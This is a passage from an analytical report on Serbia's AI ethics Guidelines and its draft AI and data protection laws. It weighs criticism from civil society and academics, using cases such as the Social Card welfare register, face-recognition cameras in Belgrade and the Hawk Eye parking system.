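The government would appoint the agency's director and approve its budget, so in her view the agency could not be independent. This is a serious problem because public bodies are among the main users of high-risk systems, and the agency would have to tell ministries to switch off their software. The EU AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially. The Data Protection Commissioner, who is independent, would keep a supervisory role, but many faults in AI systems do not involve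 personal data.

Her biggest objection is to the exemption for defence. The EU left defence out of its act because each member state regulates the matter for itself. Serbia is writing a national law, so if it copies the exemption, no other level of government can fill the gap. She cited media reports about a drone factory opened in Belgrade in cooperation with Israel as a reason to regulate the field. One could argue that military systems need a separate law because a partly public register and outside testing laboratories are poorly suited to them, but that argument would be stronger if the government were preparing such a law. NALED describes the exemption as covering both military and security purposes, so it may also reach beyond the army, depending on how the final text defines security.

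Toskić Cvetinović also objects that the text no longer includes civil society and academics, although the EU AI Act gives them a role in monitoring how AI is used. The planned law does provide for an expert Council for Artificial Intelligence. NALED says its tasks are to follow global trends, advise the government, and study the law's effects on the economy and education. Academics could do useful work there, but the tasks NALED lists do not include investigating complaints, such as one about a welfare algorithm.

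Gnjatović made her main public statements about the law before this criticism, so they do not answer it directly. In June she stressed that the law would regulate the risks of AI rather than the technology itself, and *Srbija uskoro dobija prvi zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji* (2026) adds that a human would always make the final decision. According to *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji biće usvojen do decembra ove godine* (2026), the plan in August was for a special regulatory body, a register, and documentation on how makers track the accuracy and effects of high-risk systems. This leaves open who would control the regulator.

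The data protection bill could matter as much as the AI law. It would expand the existing law from 102 to 175 articles and add rules on AI and biometric identification, according to Mijatovic in *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law*. Toskić Cvetinović says that it would restrict people's rights when organisations process their data for AI, and that parts of the Working Version lack current Serbian law's safeguards for sensitive data, such as health and welfare records. She suspects a coordinated effort to lower protection. That intention is hard to prove, but the effect would be serious even without it. While the Guidelines have been voluntary, data protection law has been one of the few binding limits on AI in Serbia, and the bill could loosen it before an AI law is in place.

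## The judgement of civil society and independent experts

Civil society groups and academics have mostly approved of the Guidelines' content. Their criticism is about how the government drafted the text, who checks compliance, and whether ministries apply it to their own systems. They read the text, interviewed people and followed public projects, but none of them tried the questionnaire on a real system.

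### Who took part in the drafting

The fullest account of the drafting is in Toskić Cvetinović's October 2024 analysis for the OSCE Mission to Serbia, *Uloga nezavisnih institucija i civilnog društva* ("The role of independent institutions and civil society"). The views are her own and not necessarily the mission's. She drew on legal texts, published reports, and interviews and focus groups with independent institutions, rights groups and media associations.

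She compares this with the drafting of the 2020–2025 AI strategy, which was much more closed. The strategy's working group consisted of officials, companies, and academics from technical subjects only. Nobody invited the Data Protection Commissioner, the Commissioner for the Protection of Equality (who handles discrimination complaints) or the Ombudsman. Rights groups told her that they had not heard about the process.

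The Data Protection Commissioner did take part in drafting the Guidelines, along with some civil society organisations working on digital rights. Toskić Cvetinović calls this somewhat better. But the call for participants was not public, and it is unclear how the government chose them. A trade union or welfare-rights group that the organisers had not thought of would probably not have known it could ask to take part.

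Serbia's Law on the Planning System sets a stricter standard for strategies and similar policy documents. The responsible body must consult citizens and associations at every stage and explain why it rejects a proposal. The law may not cover ethical guidelines adopted by a Conclusion, but the government could have followed the same procedure voluntarily.

### What outsiders can do under the Guidelines

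The Guidelines call for adequate protection for whistleblowers, civil society organisations, trade unions and others who report justified concerns about an AI system. Toskić Cvetinović found that the Guidelines give independent institutions and civil society no other role in oversight. The call for protection is only a recommendation, so in practice a nurse who reports that her hospital's software keeps ranking certain patients too low has to rely on other laws to protect her from dismissal.

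Independent institutions have powers under those other laws. The Data Protection Commissioner can inspect an organisation and order it to delete data, and organisations must ask for the Commissioner's opinion before they start any data processing that remains high-risk. The equality commissioner can take up a complaint about a discriminatory algorithm, and the Ombudsman can examine how an administrative body treated someone. Rights groups may represent people in all these proceedings.

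Cases about AI were extremely rare in 2024. Toskić Cvetinović blames this partly on a lack of information. Rights groups mostly learned about AI projects from the media, social networks or international organisations, while independent institutions learned about them when a ministry sent them a bill for comment. Public bodies could have filled this gap by publishing completed questionnaires. The government's Council for Artificial Intelligence, formed in July 2024, was unlikely to help much because it had no member from a human rights organisation or an independent institution.

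### The Guidelines as a standard for the government

In comments on 3 July 2024 on the government's draft of its second AI strategy, SHARE Foundation (2024), a Serbian digital-rights organisation, called the Guidelines one of the most important documents for the safe and ethical use of AI. It supported the new strategy but wanted the government to take the Guidelines more seriously in it.

The draft referred to ethical standards several times without explaining them, and omitted the Guidelines from its overview of relevant legal and planning documents. SHARE Foundation asked for a short summary of the four principles and seven conditions, pointing out that the government's review of the first strategy had recommended a text that readers could understand. The draft also contained a badly worded sentence that, read literally, meant ethical standards would not oppose a reduction of human rights.

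A more serious complaint was that the draft strategy promoted AI in health care, education and employment without mentioning the special analysis that the Guidelines require for high-risk systems. SHARE Foundation called this a contradiction. That is a little strong, since the Guidelines permit high-risk systems, and a ministry could promote AI in hospitals and still assess every product. But a government would plan the staff and money for such assessments in its strategy, so the omission suggests that the drafters did not expect the Guidelines to affect their own work.

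The draft had six goals, one of which was to increase the use of AI in all parts of society and the economy. SHARE Foundation also proposed dropping this goal and adding human rights conditions to several of the other five.

SHARE Foundation's judgement had become harsher by January 2026. Its report *Ka odgovornim naprednim tehnologijama u Srbiji* (2026) ("Towards responsible advanced technologies in Serbia") builds on research from 2024 that mapped 129 uses of advanced technology in the public sector. The researchers concluded that public bodies were introducing these technologies without public oversight or proper risk assessment, and that surveillance and analytical tools often used personal data without a legal basis. They also found that public bodies did not always apply the principles in Serbia's ethical documents, and that there was no clear mechanism for enforcing those principles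 or penalising irresponsible use.

The figure of 129 includes technologies that don't use AI and probably many projects older than the Guidelines, so it is not a count of systems that ignored them. "Not always" also leaves open the possibility that some bodies have applied the principles.

SHARE Foundation wants public bodies to assess a technology's effects on human rights and data protection before introducing it, and to publish the results. A supervisory body would have to approve the assessment of any high-risk system, and independent auditors would review it periodically. A public register would name the supplier, the legal basis and the official responsible. Most of these proposals would make what the Guidelines recommend mandatory and add outside review.

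### What academics make of the text

The academic article most favourable to the questionnaire is by Milenković, Vračar and Pešterić, in *The Law of the Algorithmic State in Serbia*, which describes the law as of September 2024. It describes two uses for the answers. Within one project, they can reveal a legal or ethical problem and point to a remedy. If someone collected the answers from many projects, they could also reveal faults that systems share, and perhaps the cause.

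The second use is attractive because if twenty municipalities reported that the same vendor's software mishandled missing data, another could avoid buying it. But Milenković and colleagues acknowledge that this would take a great many completed questionnaires, and organisations do not currently share their answers.

The article is less convincing on the Guidelines' legal role. It says that they and the first strategy provide a legal basis for AI in public administration, and that AI developers must follow the Guidelines although they are not mandatory. This works better as practical advice than as a description of the law. Milenković and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, under Serbia's rules of administrative procedure, only an official may weigh the facts of a case and decide it. A non-binding recommendation could not change that. The article also wrongly attributes the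 four Serbian principles to the EU expert group.

The same article reports that Serbia came 55th of 138 countries and jurisdictions in the Global Index on Responsible AI. The ranking is a rough measure of the country as a whole and does not show how much the Guidelines contributed.

In *Pravni i etički principi regulisanja veštačke inteligencije* (2026), Stefan Šokinjov, a law professor at the University of Kragujevac, checked whether each of the four Serbian principles also appears in the Asilomar, OECD, US and Council of Europe texts. He found a counterpart for all four, although some matches are loose. For example, he pairs the prohibition of harm with an Asilomar principle that people who control very advanced AI should respect the social processes on which a healthy society depends.

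He then proposed at least six principles for the planned AI law:

- technical soundness, reliability and safety
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and the prevention of discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- responsibility
- social and environmental well-being

Šokinjov's list closely matches six of the Guidelines' seven conditions. Human supervision, the first condition, appears only in a footnote to technical soundness. Dignity is not listed separately because Šokinjov found that other texts mostly treat it as part of human rights. His article therefore supports the conditions more than the four principles from which the Guidelines start. It compares documents and does not look at how anyone has used them.

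*Ethical Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Marsili, 2026) is the most pessimistic of the academic works and the least specific. It argues that weak institutions and corruption in the Western Balkans could turn ethical principles into "mere symbolic gestures", and uses Serbia as its example of a country where AI can spread without democratic safeguards. It relies mainly on political theory and earlier studies of the region and does not discuss the Guidelines. It therefore gives a reason to expect trouble with a voluntary text, but no evidence about the Guidelines themselves.

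### The Social Card

Two public-sector cases illustrate the disagreements and show what kinds of system the Guidelines would have to cover. Both began before the government adopted the Guidelines in March 2023, so they cannot prove that the Guidelines failed.

The Social Card is a national register of people who receive social assistance and people connected with them. A 2021 law established it and laid the basis for an algorithm that processes about 130 kinds of data. The Data Protection Commissioner found that the impact assessment accompanying the bill did not meet the legal requirements. The law took effect anyway, without most of the changes that rights groups and independent institutions had asked for. In October 2024, according to Toskić Cvetinović, the public still had no information about how the system worked or what logic the algorithm followed.

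The register would clearly be high-risk under the Guidelines, and the questionnaire would cover the right problems, such as whether a woman who loses her benefit can find out which record caused it.

*Pravni i etički principi regulisanja veštačke inteligencije* notes that the Guidelines also provide that a system whose results nobody can explain should be labelled a "black box". The officials who run the Social Card may be able to explain its results, but people outside the ministry cannot tell, and an internal self-assessment would not change that unless the ministry published it.

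A ministry would also have limited power to act on a bad answer. It could correct the software or publish an explanation, but parliament might have to amend the law before the register could hold less data.

### Face-recognition equipment

Plans for biometric surveillance in Belgrade became public in 2019. The Ministry of the Interior wrote an impact assessment that September, but the Commissioner found that it did not meet the law's formal requirements. Civil society organisations added that the ministry had not shown why the city needed the system.

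The ministry then tried twice to create a legal basis for it. It withdrew its first police bill in September 2021 after strong opposition from civil society and the wider public. A second bill followed in early December 2022, and the ministry withdrew it before the end of the month. Consultations in January 2023 led to neither a new bill nor a law.

Some people suspected that the police were already using face recognition. After environmental protests in late 2021, several participants received notices of minor offences although no officer had identified them on the spot. The Commissioner inspected the ministry and found that the officers' devices could not process biometric data. Marsili mentions watchdog reports of large-scale face recognition in Belgrade, but this inspection is a reason for caution in assuming that every suitable camera identifies people.

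Other public bodies were nevertheless buying such equipment. BIRN Serbia, a network of investigative journalists, found that dozens of schools, kindergartens and student dormitories had acquired cameras capable of face detection, which finds a face in the picture, or face recognition, which matches it to a person. Similar cameras covered streets, markets and municipal buildings.

Partners Serbia asked the Commissioner to investigate the cameras around children. The Commissioner collected written statements from the institutions, concluded that they were not using face recognition, and took no further action. Toskić Cvetinović objects that this left unresolved what legal basis the institutions had for buying the equipment.

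### Does self-assessment work without a checker?

Supporters hope that organisations will find and correct problems themselves. Critics consider a questionnaire nobody else reads a weak form of the verification the Serbian government promised in March 2023.

The police ministry's record gives some support to each side. In a draft impact assessment, the ministry listed ten risks of biometric surveillance, including indiscriminate use, software errors and abuse by authorised officers. So an organisation can recognise the dangers of a plan it badly wants to carry out. But the ministry still pursued the plan, and withdrew its bills only when others objected.

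The assessments of 2019 and 2021 are clearer evidence against unchecked self-assessment. Public bodies wrote both under a legal duty, and the public knows both were inadequate because the Commissioner reviewed them. If the same officials had filled in the Guidelines' questionnaire equally badly, no outside body would have been required to read their answers.

A body that checks compliance also needs enough power. The Commissioner's negative opinion did not stop the Social Card, but an order worked better against a Belgrade health centre, Dom zdravlja Stari grad. The centre's management created a database of employees' faces in the summer of 2022 to monitor their working hours. After Partners Serbia complained, the Commissioner found that the centre had no legal basis for the database and ordered it to delete the data. With the school cameras, however, the Commissioner relied on what the institutions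 wrote about themselves, which is not very different from self-assessment.

These are only a few cases, all about data protection, and Toskić Cvetinović belongs to the organisation that brought two of them. Still, the Commissioner's decisions are documented, and they support the critics on this point.

### Do the Guidelines reach the state's own systems?

The Guidelines formally apply to both the Social Card and face recognition, which fall under the high-risk list. Getting officials to notice that the Guidelines apply is harder.

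A head teacher who orders security cameras may not realise that she is buying an AI system, particularly if the face-recognition function stays switched off. Even if she completed the questionnaire, none of its seven conditions would require her to explain why a kindergarten needs such cameras. Toskić Cvetinović suggests that the government consider human rights guidelines for public procurement of AI. That seems a good place to start, because a school must follow a purchase procedure even if its staff have never heard of AI ethics.

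Specialists disagree about how much AI the state uses. Milenković and colleagues describe its use as limited and treat Belgrade's parking control as virtually the only documented example in administrative decision-making. They do not discuss the Social Card. SHARE Foundation counted 129 uses, but it included a much wider range of technologies. The lack of a public register makes it difficult to say how many systems should have gone through the questionnaire.

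Since 2020, the parking system *Oko sokolovo* ("Hawk Eye") has used cars with cameras to read the number plates of parked vehicles, and it automatically issues a ticket if the driver has not paid. When a car seems to be parked illegally, a police officer is supposed to review the record first. Careful review matters because the system cannot tell when a driver has only stopped to let a passenger out. Milenković and colleagues could not establish how thoroughly officers review the records, and there are no public figures on complaints. Under the Guidelines' first condition, the city would have to ask whether the officer really controls the decision or just approves it.

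### Is consultation by invitation enough?

The invited group was an improvement on the one that wrote the first strategy, and it included the Data Protection Commissioner, the institution with the most relevant experience. A small group can also work faster than a public consultation.

The police bills are the best argument for opening the process further. Toskić Cvetinović treats their withdrawal as proof that everyone concerned needs a say when the state plans to use AI. But consultation guarantees very little, as the Social Card law shows. Its sponsors heard the objections and did not act on most of them.

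A public call would probably have changed little in the seven conditions, because the drafters took those from the EU. It could have made more difference to supervision and publication, where Serbia had to make its own choices. Toskić Cvetinović and SHARE Foundation have since asked for compulsory, published impact assessments. The groups the government did invite may have asked for the same.
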